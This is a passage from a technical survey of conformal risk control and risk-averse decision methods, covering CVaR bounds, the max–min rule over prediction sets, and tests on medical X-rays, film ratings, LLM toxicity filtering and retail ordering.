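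For the retailer, with t = 0 and β = 0.2, the formula multiplies every loss by five and gives 150λ. With a CVaR limit of 30, the retailer can order up to 20% of the full amount. The imaginary worst case accounts for a third of the 150λ. With 19 cases and β = 0.05, that case alone raises the bound to the worst possible loss, whatever t is, so the method adds no information beyond B. The bound can be useful only if the number of cases plus one exceeds 1/β.

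Yeh and colleagues tried this on a battery that buys and sells electricity. A model predicted prices for the next 24 hours, an optimizer planned when to charge and discharge, and λ scaled the plan up or down. On test data, the average CVaR of the losses was 1.3–1.6 with a limit of 2, 3.3–4.0 with a limit of 5, and 6.6–8.1 with a limit of 10.

Protecting against rarer losses lowered the average result (profit less penalties for hard use of the battery). With the limit at 10, it fell from 35.6 at a tail share of 0.1 to 9.0 at a tail share of 0.01. Training the price model with the CVaR control built in improved the average result by 7.2–22.6% over adding the control afterward.

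The method's weak point is the bound B. It makes explicit what information about the tail is missing, but someone has to choose its value. Yeh and colleagues set it at 100λ because no loss in their training and validation data had exceeded that. A price spike larger than any in those data would violate an assumption of the proof.

### Bounding every quantile at once

The guarantee of conformal risk control, like that of split conformal prediction, holds on average over the calibration sets that the user might have drawn. Quantile risk control guarantees that, with a chosen probability such as 90%, the calibration set the user has drawn leads to a setting whose risk is within the limit, which users may find easier to apply.

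*Quantile Risk Control* (Snell, Zollo and colleagues, 2022) uses the sorted losses of held-out cases to calculate upper bounds that hold for every quantile of the true loss distribution at once. VaR and CVaR depend only on the quantiles, so the user can calculate bounds on both at any tail share. The method needs independent cases from an unchanging distribution and, for CVaR, a known maximum loss. *Prompt Risk Control* (2023) uses these bounds to screen prompts for a language model. Its guarantee covers all the accepted prompts together, so it holds for whichever one the user picks.

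Bounding every quantile makes the result very cautious for any one risk measure. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates the CVaR directly and adds a margin based on the estimate's standard error. The estimate is an L-statistic, a weighted average of sorted data. The margin relies on the estimate being roughly normally distributed, so the guarantee holds only in the limit as the number of calibration cases grows.

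Shi, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control*, show how much this matters with small samples. They tested four methods on tumor images, photographs with several labels, and comments that express emotions, measuring loss as the share of true pixels or labels that the model missed. Each method had 200 calibration cases and had to keep the CVaR, here the average loss over the worst fifth of cases, at or below 0.4 in at least 90% of 1,000 runs.

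| Method | Runs within the limit | Average distance from the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Order statistics | 100% | 0.34–0.37 |
| One-sided Berk-Jones bound | 100% | 0.32–0.34 |
| L-statistics | 84% | – |
| Occupancy-based | 92.5–96% | 0.08–0.14 |

The first two methods, which bound every quantile, kept the actual CVaR below a fifth of the user's limit. On the photographs, they did this by listing about seven labels per picture, while the occupancy-based method listed about three. The L-statistics method was less cautious but fell short of the required 90% in all three tasks.

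The occupancy-based method extends the argument about ranks from one new case to many. The sorted calibration losses divide the range of losses into bins, and every way of distributing the future losses over those bins is equally likely. With two calibration losses and two future ones, for example, there are six arrangements, so the chance that both future losses exceed both past ones is one in six. The method treats each future loss as equal to the top of its bin, calculates the CVaR for each arrangement, and finds the value that the CVaR doesn't exceed in 90% of them. With large samples, it draws arrangements at random instead of listing them all. It still needs a maximum loss for the top bin. Shi and colleagues leave changing conditions to later work.

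### Tail risk in language-model outputs

Chen and colleagues designed the L-statistics method for language models whose answers are mostly harmless but occasionally toxic. It uses a sample of prompts, several answers to each, a machine's toxicity score for every answer, and human ratings of the same answers. The method sets a cut-off on the machine's score. For each prompt, the loss is the worst human rating among the answers below the cut-off, or zero if no answer is below it and the system declines to reply. The method picks the highest cut-off at which the estimated CVaR plus its margin stays within the limit.

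Once the cut-off is set, the system needs no more human ratings. It generates answers until one scores below the cut-off. The guarantee holds however much the machine's scores disagree with the human ratings. Greater disagreement only lowers the cut-off, so the system has to generate more answers before it finds a usable one.

Chen and colleagues tested this on 10,000 prompts with the model Llama 2 7B, using 6,000 of them for calibration. At tail shares of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1, the L-statistics method kept the average CVaR within the limit and needed fewer attempts per answer than two methods that bound every quantile. The normal approximation is much safer with 6,000 calibration prompts than with 200, which may explain why the method did better here than in the tests by Shi and colleagues. But the "human" ratings came from Detoxify, a program that detects toxic text, and the machine scorer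 was a deliberately biased version of the same program. The test therefore supports the statistics but doesn't show how well the method works with ratings from real people. The guarantee also no longer holds if users start sending different kinds of prompts.

### Controlling CVaR while conditions change

Adaptive conformal inference can correct a miss rate one case at a time because a miss rate is an average over all cases. CVaR averages only the losses in the tail, so a single large loss can change both the cut-off for the tail and which earlier losses fall in it. *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk Via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) solves this problem by keeping a running estimate of the cut-off, t. After each loss, the method calculates t plus 1/β times any excess of the loss over t. It turns the dial down if the result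 is above the limit and up if it is below, then updates t.

For bounded losses, this guarantees that the CVaR of all the losses in a run of T cases is at most the limit plus C/√T, where C is a constant. The guarantee holds for any sequence of such losses, but C/√T shrinks slowly. With losses between 0 and 1, a tail share of 0.15 and the step size that Chen and colleagues used, their theorems allow the CVaR to exceed the limit by more than 0.5 after 1,000 cases and by about 0.16 after 10,000. These are worst-case figures, and the CVaR was much closer to the limit in their tests.

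In one test, the share of toxic answers from a language model rose over time or jumped up and down. The method kept the CVaR of toxicity close to its limit of 0.1. A fixed cut-off, calibrated on the first 1,000 samples, was far stricter than necessary.

In the other test, the method divided money between US stocks and government bonds from 1991 to 2025, with a limit of 1% on the average loss over the worst 15% of days. Over the whole period, the CVaR stayed close to the limit, but it rose somewhat during the dot-com crash, the 2008 financial crisis and the turmoil after 2020. The method cut the share of stocks sharply in 2008 and after 2020, but it could react only to losses that had already happened. The guarantee applies to the whole period, so it would not have protected an investor who needed the money during one of those crises.

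## From prediction sets to guaranteed choices

A prediction set with guaranteed coverage doesn't determine which strategy to choose. Under the max–min rule, the decision maker finds the worst utility each strategy could have over the set, then chooses the strategy whose worst utility is highest. Kiyani and colleagues proved that a decision maker who maximizes VaR can follow this rule without loss, as long as the sets suit the decision. The proof doesn't extend to CVaR. Three papers from 2026 adapt the approach to expected loss, to separate guarantees for each strategy, and to outcomes that depend on the strategy chosen.

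### The max–min rule

Kiyani and colleagues tested the rule on chest X-rays. Each image belongs to one of four conditions, and the strategies are no action, antibiotics, quarantine and further testing. They used these utilities:

| Strategy | Patient is normal | Patient has pneumonia | Patient has COVID-19 | Patient has lung opacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Antibiotics | 2 | 10 | 3 | 4 |
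| Quarantine | 2 | 3 | 10 | 4 |
| Further testing | 4 | 7 | 8 | 10 |

Suppose the prediction set for an image is "normal or COVID-19". The strategies' worst utilities over that set are 0, 2, 2 and 4, and the rule recommends further testing because its worst utility, 4, is the highest. The 4 is a utility certificate, a level that the chosen strategy reaches with probability at least 1 − α. If the sets contain the true condition in 95% of cases, the utility equals or exceeds the certificate in at least 95% of cases.

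With this table, the rule takes no action only when the set contains just "normal". It chooses antibiotics only when the set contains just pneumonia, and quarantine only when it contains just COVID-19. For any set with two or more conditions, it chooses further testing.

Comparing more strategies can't weaken the certificate here, because the patient's condition is the same whatever the doctor does. When the set contains the true condition, every strategy, including the one the rule picks, yields at least its worst utility over the set.

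Kiyani and colleagues also prove that, for any α below one half, no other rule that uses only the sets gives a better worst-case guarantee. Taking no action when the set is "normal or COVID-19" has a guaranteed utility of 0 because, as far as the set shows, every such patient could have COVID-19. But the result applies to someone who knows only the set and its coverage. A doctor who also knows that the patient is 97% likely to be healthy could reasonably prefer no action.

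### The equivalence theorem

Calibrated probabilities suit an expected-utility maximizer, who can act as if they were true. Kiyani and colleagues looked for the counterpart for someone who maximizes VaR. Ideally she would find, for each case, the strategy with the highest α-quantile of utility. That requires the true probabilities for each case, which a finite sample can't reveal without further assumptions. They therefore impose the guarantee on average over cases:

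choose a strategy a(x) and a certificate ν(x) for every case x, to maximize the average of ν(X), subject to P(u(a(X), Y) ≥ ν(X)) ≥ 1 − α

Here X is what the decision maker sees, such as an X-ray, Y is the outcome, and u is the utility.

A second problem works through prediction sets instead:

choose a set C(x) for every case x, to maximize the average of the highest worst-case utility over C(X), subject to P(Y is in C(X)) ≥ 1 − α

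The theorem is that both problems have the same best value, even though the version with sets reduces everything known about a case to a list and then assumes the worst outcome on it.

To get from a policy to sets, take any strategies and certificates that satisfy the first constraint. For each case, let the set contain every outcome for which the chosen strategy reaches its certificate. The outcome is then in the set exactly when the utility reaches the certificate, so the coverage is at least 1 − α. The chosen strategy's worst utility over the set is at least its certificate, and the max–min rule can only match or improve on that. (If no outcome reaches the certificate, the proof puts the most favorable outcome in the set.)

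Conversely, if the sets have enough coverage, the max–min choice and its worst utility form a valid strategy and certificate, as in the X-ray example.

Simeone gives a short proof, for a single case with known probabilities, that a strategy's VaR equals the highest worst-case utility over any set of outcomes with probability at least 1 − α. Suppose strategy A has utility 100 with probability 0.9 and −200 otherwise. At α = 0.1, the best set leaves out the loss, so the worst utility over that set is 100, which is also A's VaR.

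The best prediction sets depend on the manager's utilities, so a set that is optimal for one manager may be poor for another. This is a practical drawback compared with calibrated probabilities, which can serve many managers with different goals. Kiyani and colleagues leave open whether a single method could serve many risk-averse users at once.

### Why the theorem does not cover CVaR

Suppose the market is normal with probability 0.9 and in a downturn otherwise. Strategy A pays 100 in a normal market and −200 in a downturn, B pays 60 and 20, and C pays 45 either way. At α = 0.1, the set containing only "normal market" has the required 90% coverage. The worst utilities over this set are 100 for A, 60 for B and 45 for C, so the max–min rule picks A.

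The max–min rule would still pick A if the downturn loss were 20,000, and the certificate of 100 would still be correct, since A pays 100 in 90% of cases. CVaR with a tail share of 0.1 picks C because it averages exactly the cases the set leaves out. If α were 0.05, the set would have to include the downturn, and the max–min rule would also pick C.

Like any guarantee based on coverage, the certificate limits how often the utility falls short but not by how much. A system advertised as "risk-averse" because of this theorem may therefore recommend a strategy with a small chance of a ruinous loss.

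### How the best sets use the permitted misses

Kiyani and colleagues also derive the form of the best sets. For a case x and a coverage level t, let θ(x, t) be the highest utility that any strategy reaches with probability at least t. θ never increases as t increases. The problem is then to choose coverage levels, one for each case, that maximize the average θ while keeping the average coverage at least 1 − α.

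The solution puts a price k on coverage. For each case, it chooses the t that maximizes

θ(x, t) + k × t

The same k applies to every case, and it has to be just high enough for the average coverage to reach 1 − α.

In a simplified version of the X-ray problem, suppose the only possible conditions are normal and COVID-19. Half of the patients are "clear", with a 95% chance of being normal, and half are "doubtful", with a 60% chance. The set "normal" has a certificate of 10, and the set "normal or COVID-19" has a certificate of 4, so adding COVID-19 lowers the certificate by 6. It raises coverage by only 0.05 for a clear patient, which is worthwhile if k is above 120, and by 0.4 for a doubtful patient, which is worthwhile if k is above 15.

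If all doubtful patients get the larger set, average coverage is 97.5%, more than the 90% required when α = 0.1. The best solution therefore shrinks the set to "normal" for 37.5% of the doubtful patients, which lowers coverage to exactly 90% and raises the average certificate from 7 to about 8.1. Those patients get no treatment, although each has a 40% chance of COVID-19.

This happens because the guarantee holds only on average over patients. A doctor who calculated VaR patient by patient would send every doubtful one for testing. Kiyani and colleagues note that their approach can also require the guarantee within groups chosen in advance. Requiring 90% among the doubtful patients would lower the untreated share of that group from 37.5% to 25%.

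### Risk-Averse Calibration

In practice nobody knows the true probabilities. Risk-Averse Calibration (RAC), the algorithm that Kiyani and colleagues built on this theory, uses a model's probabilities in their place and corrects the price k on held-out data:

1. Train a model that gives a probability for every possible outcome.
2. For each coverage level t, find the highest utility that some strategy reaches with a predicted probability of at least t.
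3. For a given k, choose the t that maximizes this utility plus k × t. The provisional set contains every outcome for which the matching strategy reaches that utility.
4. For each possible outcome y of the new case, pretend that y is the truth and add the case to the n calibration cases. Find the lowest k at which the provisional sets contain the truth in at least a share 1 − α of the n + 1 cases.
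5. Keep y if the new case's set at that k includes it.
6. Apply the max–min rule to the outcomes that remain, and report the chosen strategy with its worst utility as the certificate.

If the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, the certificate holds with probability at least 1 − α. As with other conformal methods, the guarantee holds even if the model is poor, but the certificates are lower. Because step 4 goes through the outcomes one at a time, the algorithm suits a short list of diagnoses better than a continuous quantity such as profit.

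As the required coverage rises, many conformal methods only add outcomes to their prediction sets, but the sets used here can change completely. Suppose a model gives an image a 45% chance of being normal, 20% each for pneumonia and COVID-19, and 15% for lung opacity. At 45% coverage, the best set is "normal", for which taking no action has a utility of 10. At 50%, the best set contains only the three diseases, because further testing has a utility of at least 7 for each of them. Above 55%, it contains all four conditions, and the certificate is 4.

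### Tests on X-rays and film ratings

For the X-ray test, Kiyani and colleagues used 70% of a public image database to train a standard image classifier, 10% for calibration and 20% for testing. One comparison method, "best response", calibrated the model's probabilities and chose the strategy with the highest expected utility. The other comparison methods applied the max–min rule to three existing kinds of conformal set.

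Best response had the highest average utility, but it took no action in over 60% of COVID-19 cases. At α = 0.02, RAC reduced that to under 10%, with an average utility less than 5% below that of best response. RAC also had higher certificates and average utility than the other conformal methods. Those methods used the same max–min rule as RAC, so its advantage over them must come from designing the sets around the utilities.

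The second test used MovieLens, a dataset of film ratings from 1 to 5. The utility of recommending a film was its rating minus 3, and the utility of not recommending it was 0. Best response recommends a film when its average predicted rating is above 3. The max–min rule recommends it only if the prediction set contains no rating below 3. At α = 0.05, RAC made 75% fewer recommendations of films the user had rated 1 or 2, and its average utility was 15% lower.

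The loss from caution was therefore at least three times as large for films as for X-rays. This loss depends on the utilities, and the medical ones have little authority because Kiyani and colleagues designed them with one of OpenAI's ChatGPT models as a proof of concept. They recommend a more thorough approach for real clinical use.

### Would different utilities do the same?

Best response made no mistake according to its own utility table. For a COVID-19 patient, no action scores 0 and further testing scores 8, so a missed case loses 8. For a healthy person, testing scores 4 and no action scores 10, so an unnecessary test loses 6. The table therefore treats a missed case as only a third worse than an unnecessary test. Someone who finds it unacceptable to miss 60% of cases would probably reject these utilities too.

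The choice of action can depend heavily on the utilities assigned, as a calculation that is not in the paper shows. Suppose again that only normal and COVID-19 are possible, and let p be the probability of normal. The expected utility of taking no action is 10p, and that of further testing is 4p + 8(1 − p), so taking no action is better when p exceeds 0.57. If a missed case has a utility of −50 instead of 0, the expected utility of taking no action becomes 10p − 50(1 − p), and the threshold rises to 0.91.

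| Utility of taking no action on COVID-19 | Probability of normal above which no action beats testing |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.57 |
| −50 | 0.91 |
| −100 | 0.95 |
| −286 | 0.98 |

Expected utility can therefore be made as cautious about missed cases as anyone likes. The X-ray test compares the two rules under one lenient table, so it can't show whether RAC's advantage on missed cases comes from the rule or from making up for harm that the table understates. Kiyani and colleagues list the effect of wrongly specified utilities as a question for future work.

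RAC still has advantages over restating the utilities. A threshold of 0.91 protects patients only if the model's probabilities are accurate near that level, whereas RAC's average guarantee holds even for a bad model. Restating the utilities also requires someone to choose the −50, which may be uncomfortable.

However, choosing α for RAC requires a similar judgment. For a patient considered alone, α = 0.02 permits a set without COVID-19 only if the probability of normal is at least 0.98. An expected-utility maximizer would apply the same threshold if she scored a missed case at −286. RAC can apply a lower threshold to some patients because it averages over all of them. An α of 0.02 may be easier to agree on than a score of −286, but it leaves implicit how many unnecessary tests the user will accept to avoid one missed case.

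### Counting the outcomes outside the set

Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, keep the prediction sets but return to expected loss. They look for the strategy with the lowest expected loss in the worst case, when all that anyone knows is that the set contains the truth with probability at least 1 − α. In terms of utility, each strategy's score is

(1 − α) × worst utility inside the set + α × worst utility outside it

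If no outcome outside the set is worse than the worst one inside it, the score is the worst utility inside. The formula comes from imagining an opponent who picks the probabilities to minimize expected utility. The opponent can put a probability of at most α on the worst outcome outside the set, and puts the rest on the worst outcome inside.

In the market example with α = 0.1 and the set "normal market", A scores 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (−200) = 70. B scores 56 and C scores 45, so this rule also picks A. But if A lost 2,000 in a downturn, its score would fall to −110 and this rule would pick B, while the max–min rule would still pick A.

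Wang and Dobriban repeated the X-ray test with 20 random splits of the data. Their algorithm, Risk-Optimal Conformal Prediction (ROCP), builds sets to suit the new score. With the original utilities, ROCP had a slightly higher average loss than RAC but made fewer critical mistakes, which means it chose the worst possible strategy for a patient's condition less often. Best response had the lowest average loss but made far more critical mistakes.

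They then multiplied the losses from wrongly treating or ignoring a sick patient by ten and left the losses from further testing unchanged. RAC's average loss now rose sharply as α grew, while ROCP's stayed stable and nearly matched best response's. ROCP also almost eliminated critical mistakes, whereas RAC made them about as often as before.

The utilities explain much of this difference. For any given set of conditions, the max–min rule recommends the same strategy under either version of the losses, but the new score changes with the losses. When the set is "normal", the score is now 10 − 100α for no action and 4 for further testing, so the new rule switches to testing once α exceeds 0.06. It also switches to testing from quarantine at an α of about 0.03 when the set is "COVID-19", and from antibiotics at about 0.045 when the set is "pneumonia". With ordinary conformal sets, the new rule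 consistently had lower losses than max–min at α = 0.05 and above.

With the harsher test's tenfold losses and only two possible conditions, best response takes no action only if the probability of normal exceeds 0.94. Its average loss in that test was again very low, which suggests that ordinary expected utility works well for severe harms when the utilities are restated to include them and the probabilities are reasonably calibrated.

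Wang and Dobriban ran a second test, which they describe as a toy experiment, on street images. A pretrained object detector estimated whether anything was close ahead, to the left or to the right. On the same prediction sets, their rule had lower losses than max–min from α = 0.03 upward. RAC's losses began to rise at about that level.

The new score has two weak points. Its derivation assumes that coverage holds for every individual case, which conformal prediction can't generally guarantee, so the evidence that it works with average coverage is experimental. It also requires the lowest utility of any outcome outside the set. With four diagnoses, this can be read from the table, but for a business loss with no clear limit, someone has to set a maximum, as with the conformal methods for CVaR.

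### A guarantee for each strategy

In the example of clear and doubtful patients, RAC's theory met its 90% target exactly, but certificates failed for about 15% of the patients who got no action and for none of those sent for testing. A manager faces the same problem if a system's safe recommendations make up for the failures of its bold ones. Before she closes a store on the system's advice, she wants to know how often its advice to close a store succeeds.

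Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee*, require the guarantee to hold separately for every strategy a:

P(utility ≥ certificate, given that the system recommends a) ≥ 1 − α

In the example, this would cut the share of doubtful patients who go untreated from 37.5% to about 17%. The average certificate would fall from about 8.1 to 7.5.

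The requirement is hard to meet because widening a patient's prediction set can change the recommendation, which moves the patient into a different group. Zhu and colleagues propose an algorithm, AC-RAC, that has a separate coverage parameter for each strategy instead of the single k. It fits all the parameters together on the calibration data, with the same kind of asymmetric penalty used to train models to predict quantiles.

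The theorem behind AC-RAC guarantees that sets with the required coverage produce valid strategies and certificates, but a policy chosen directly might have higher certificates than any sets can provide. Zhu and colleagues describe a specialized treatment that is best for a few easy cases and bad for the rest. A policy chosen directly could reserve it for the easy cases. The max–min rule applied to prediction sets may also choose it for borderline cases, and avoiding harm in those cases can require larger sets or a return to the default treatment.

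In tests on the X-ray images at α = 0.05, averaged over 40 runs, only AC-RAC met the target for every strategy. RAC and two standard conformal methods covered some strategies too often and others too rarely. None of those three recommended quarantine, while AC-RAC did so for 2.72% of the images. AC-RAC also made far fewer critical errors, but its average certificate was slightly lower than RAC's. On the film ratings, AC-RAC's certificates were about as high as RAC's, and it again made far fewer critical errors.

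The set sizes indicate that the caution consisted largely of recommending further testing. RAC's sets contained 3.25 of the four conditions on average, and AC-RAC's contained 3.37. These methods include every condition for which the strategy reaches its certificate, so a large set isn't necessarily a sign of a poor model. But with this utility table, the max–min rule recommends further testing whenever a set has two or more conditions. Given RAC's average, at most a quarter of its sets can have just one condition, so it must have recommended testing for at least three quarters of the images. A hospital with limited testing capacity couldn't follow that advice, and the utilities don't account for the limit.

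The guarantee for each strategy is only a minimum, and it can be much too cautious for strategies that the system rarely recommends. Zhu and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the coverage, which is 1 − α plus the number of strategies divided by the product of n + 1 and the probability of the recommendation. With 999 calibration cases, four strategies and a recommendation made 2.72% of the time, that limit is above 100%, so it doesn't constrain the coverage. The method also needs a finite list of strategies. Zhu and colleagues suggest CVaR for future work.

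### When the strategy changes the outcome

Unlike a doctor's choice of treatment, which doesn't change the condition the X-ray shows, a retailer's choice of price changes how much it sells. Each of the retailer's strategies therefore has its own possible outcome and needs its own prediction set, but the retailer sees only the outcome of the strategy it chose.

Giving every strategy a 90% interval doesn't guarantee 90% coverage for the chosen strategy, because the max–min rule uses the intervals to choose. Suppose ten strategies would each yield exactly 50 every month. In any month, nine of the intervals run from 40 to 60 and the other runs from 70 to 90. The strategies take turns having the wrong interval, so each strategy's interval is correct in nine months out of ten. The max–min rule picks the interval with the highest lower end, which is always the wrong one, so the coverage for the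 chosen strategy is zero.

Errors are rarely this unfavorable in practice, but the effect is still large when they are independent. Suppose the strategies are equally good, the estimates have normally distributed errors, and each interval extends 1.645 standard deviations on either side of its estimate. The rule then picks the strategy with the highest estimate, which is another form of the optimizer's curse.

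| Number of strategies | Coverage for each strategy | Coverage for the chosen strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 3 | 90% | 86% |
| 10 | 90% | 60% |
| 30 | 90% | 21% |

One simple remedy for ten strategies is to give each a 99% interval. All ten intervals then contain the true outcomes at least 90% of the time, so the chosen strategy's interval is correct at least that often. But this makes the intervals wide, and split conformal prediction would need at least 99 calibration cases for each strategy.

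*Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (Zheng and Jin, 2026) defines policy-coupled coverage, which requires the outcome of the strategy that the max–min rule picks to fall inside that strategy's set in at least a share 1 − α of cases. The paper proves that max–min is again the best rule for such sets. It also extends the equivalence theorem by showing that the best sets of this kind have the same average certificate as the best policy chosen directly.

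Building the sets involves a circle, since the sets determine the choice and the choice determines which outcomes the sets must cover. Zheng and Jin break it by settling the recommendations before the final calibration:

1. Use one batch of past records to train a model of the outcome under each strategy.
2. Use a second batch to fix which strategy the system will recommend in each kind of case.
3. From a third batch, keep only the records in which someone actually used the strategy that the system would have recommended. Calibrate the sets on those records, in a way that leaves the recommendations unchanged.

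The records kept in step 3 may not be typical, because past managers will have used the recommended strategy more often in some situations than in others. The method corrects for this by weighting each record by one over the probability that the manager would use that strategy. If managers cut prices in a quarter of similar months, a record of a price cut counts four times. The system has to know or estimate these probabilities, and it can't be calibrated for a strategy that nobody has tried, because there are no records of it.

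In simulations with three strategies and four possible outcomes, this method kept its coverage close to the target. RAC, which ignored the strategy's effect on the outcome, fell slightly short. A model without conformal calibration also missed the target and had the lowest certificates.

The real-data test used a marketing experiment on 64,000 customers. A random third got no email and the rest got one, and the outcome was whether the customer then visited the retailer's website. Zheng and Jin chose these utilities:

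| Strategy | Customer doesn't visit | Customer visits |
|---|---|---|
| No email | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Email | 0.10 | 0.90 |

For α from 0.02 to 0.20, the new method had coverage close to the target and higher average certificates than RAC. This time RAC covered more outcomes than necessary. Ignoring the effect of the strategy can therefore produce too little coverage in one setting and too much in another.

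The gain had two sources. At small values of α, both methods recommended very few emails, but for customers who would get no email, the new method more often ruled out a visit, which raised the certificate from 0.25 to 0.40. At larger values, the new method recommended emails for more customers than RAC did. The prediction set for an emailed customer almost always contained only "visits", so the certificate was 0.90.

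Those certificates of 0.90 may be unreliable, because coverage is averaged over all customers and can meet the target even if most of the emailed customers never visit. At α = 0.2, the system could email 10% of customers, have none of them visit, and use only half of its permitted misses. Each of those emails would have a certificate of 0.90 and an actual utility of 0.10. The comparison with RAC also uses certified utility, so it doesn't show that the retailer would have earned more. Zhu and colleagues' method gives a separate guarantee for each strategy, which would rule out such a concentration of failures, but it assumes that the user's choice of strategy doesn't affect the outcome.

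## A full scoring system tested on retail data

TRUST-ESD combines the parts described so far into one system that starts with a list of strategies and ends with a manager's review. In a test on retail sales data, a CVaR rule reduced losses in the worst cases by 29% and average utility by about 3%, compared with picking the highest predicted utility. The complete system reportedly did better, but several of the reported figures don't match the system's own formulas, and no managers took part in the test.

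### Six ways to stock a shop

Qiu and colleagues give the system a demand forecast and six fixed rules for how much to order.

| Strategy | Order when predicted demand is 100 | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-saving | 90 | Running out |
| Conservative | 105 | Slight overstock |
| Promotion | 115 | Cost of the promotion |
| Aggressive | 125 | High holding cost |
| Capacity expansion | 130, or the capacity limit if lower | Fixed cost of expanding |
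| Risk-control | Upper end of the demand interval | Higher inventory cost |

The utility of an order is the revenue from the units sold, minus the cost of the whole order, a holding cost for each unsold unit, a penalty for each unit of unmet demand and any cost of the strategy itself. These costs and penalties determine which orders are cautious, but Qiu and colleagues don't state the values they used, so "risk-control" could easily be the largest order of the six.

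Besbes and Rieger (2026), in *Beyond Expected Profit*, study the same kind of ordering problem without the penalty for unmet demand. The order with the best CVaR of profit is then the demand quantile at

β × b / (b + h)

where b is the profit lost on each unit short and h is the loss on each unsold unit. With β = 1, this gives the order with the highest average profit. A smaller tail share never leads to a larger order, because the worst cases are those in which demand is low.

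Suppose a product costs 6, sells for 10 and is worthless if unsold, and demand is equally likely to be anywhere from 50 to 150. Ordering 90 units maximizes average profit, while ordering 58 maximizes CVaR at β = 0.2. The upper end of the central 90% interval for demand is 145.

| Order | Average profit, no penalty | CVaR, β = 0.2, no penalty | CVaR, β = 0.2, penalty of 10 per unit short |
|---|---|---|---|
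| 58 | 229 | 216 | −588 |
| 90 | 280 | 60 | −140 |
| 145 | 129 | −270 | −270 |

Without a penalty for running out of stock, ordering the upper end is the riskiest of the three choices. With a penalty of 10, it is safer than ordering 58 but riskier than ordering 90. The name "Risk-control" is therefore justified only if running out of stock is expensive enough.

### From predictions to a score

For each strategy, TRUST-ESD goes through these steps:

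1. A model predicts a lower, a middle and an upper quantile of utility. The middle one, the median, serves as the predicted utility.
2. Conformal calibration adjusts the outer two quantiles to form an interval. Its width is the uncertainty score.
3. The system samples utilities from the interval and calculates the CVaR of the losses. A weighted sum of this CVaR, the probability of a loss and the probability of breaking a policy gives the model's risk estimate.
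4. The system finds the most similar past decisions in its "risk memory". It averages how far their utility fell short of the prediction, their realized risk, their policy violations and whether a manager overrode them. It then blends this average with the model's risk estimate.
5. Company policies, written as code, return pass or fail. The share of policies passed is the compliance score.

The system then calculates

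score = w₁ × utility − w₂ × width − w₃ × risk + w₄ × compliance − w₅ × violation

after putting utility, width and risk on a common scale. "Violation" is 1 if the strategy breaks a mandatory policy and 0 otherwise. The system recommends the strategy with the highest score among those that pass every mandatory policy, so the last term is zero for every strategy it can choose. A manager then accepts, revises or overrides the recommendation.

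Qiu and colleagues don't say how they sample from the interval. If they sample uniformly, CVaR depends only on the interval's midpoint and width, so the score penalizes width twice, directly through w₂ and again through the CVaR in the risk term. If the interval is also symmetric around the median, CVaR adds no information beyond the predicted utility and the width, and only changes how much weight each gets.

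The memory partly addresses the optimizer's curse because it marks down strategies that resemble past disappointments. However, it counts overestimates without offsetting them against underestimates. Forecasts that are right on average, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 20, would still get an average penalty of about 8 before weighting. The memory also treats a strategy as riskier if managers overrode similar ones, even if those managers were wrong.

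### Turning sales records into decisions

Qiu and colleagues tested the system on two public datasets, Rossmann Store Sales and M5. They split the data by time, training the models on the earliest records and using successively later ones to tune the settings, calibrate the intervals and test the result. This design is sound because a random split would have let the models train on records later than some of those used to test them. They scored each strategy by calculating what its order would have earned given the recorded demand or sales.

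They describe each case as a product in a store at a particular time, which suits M5, a dataset of Walmart sales. Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2022), in *M5 accuracy competition*, count 42,840 series, 30,490 of them at the most detailed level. The description doesn't suit the data from Rossmann, a drugstore chain, which a course page from RPI, an American university, describes as a panel of stores over time. A store's total sales are not a quantity of a single product that a manager could order.

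Most of the series in M5 have sporadic sales, according to the University of Nicosia's *M5 competition*. When predicted demand is zero, the data can't distinguish five of the six strategies because they all order nothing, and only Risk-control can differ. Qiu and colleagues don't report which products they used or how many decisions they tested.

Sales records can also understate demand. *What is the Value of Censored Data?* (2026) explains that a retailer that runs out of stock sees only what it sold. If a shop stocked 40 units and customers wanted 60, the record shows 40. A test based on that record would count 20 units of a 60-unit order as unsold, even though customers would have bought them. This biases the results against large orders unless the analyst corrects for it.

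The test also puts the Promotion strategy at a disadvantage because it applies the same recorded demand to every strategy, even though a promotion should raise demand. It therefore counts the promotion's cost but not the extra sales.

The amount of data matters more for a CVaR rule than for one based on average profit. Besbes and Rieger compare rules that set an order using past demand with the best order for someone who knows the true demand distribution. Their CVaR reflects both sampling luck and uncertain future demand. In the worst case, the best such rule needs about four times as much data to halve its shortfall in average profit, but about sixteen times as much to halve its shortfall in CVaR.

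### CVaR against the highest predicted utility

The table gives the results for the most relevant methods. Tail loss is the CVaR of losses, so lower is better. The last column is calculated from the other figures.

| Method | Average utility | Tail loss | Risk exposure | Risk-adjusted utility | Implied penalty weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility-Only | 0.836 | 0.369 | 0.284 | 0.704 | 0.46 |
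| Uncertainty-Penalized | 0.821 | 0.302 | 0.224 | 0.758 | 0.28 |
| CVaR-Risk | 0.812 | 0.263 | 0.196 | 0.781 | 0.16 |
| Deep Ensembles | 0.823 | 0.286 | 0.211 | 0.755 | 0.32 |
| Full TRUST-ESD | 0.818 | 0.218 | 0.162 | 0.815 | 0.02 |

The comparison between Utility-Only and CVaR-Risk is the cleanest test of CVaR because their forecasts are almost equally accurate. Average utility falls from 0.836 with Utility-Only to 0.812 with CVaR-Risk, while tail loss falls from 0.369 to 0.263. For a shop that a bad month could ruin, the smaller tail loss might be well worth the drop in average utility.

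Even this comparison changes more than the selection rule, since CVaR-Risk also has calibrated intervals and Utility-Only doesn't. The Uncertainty-Penalized method, which has calibrated intervals but no CVaR, achieves nearly two thirds of the reduction in tail loss. CVaR seems to account for the rest, lowering tail loss from 0.302 to 0.263 and average utility by a further 0.009.

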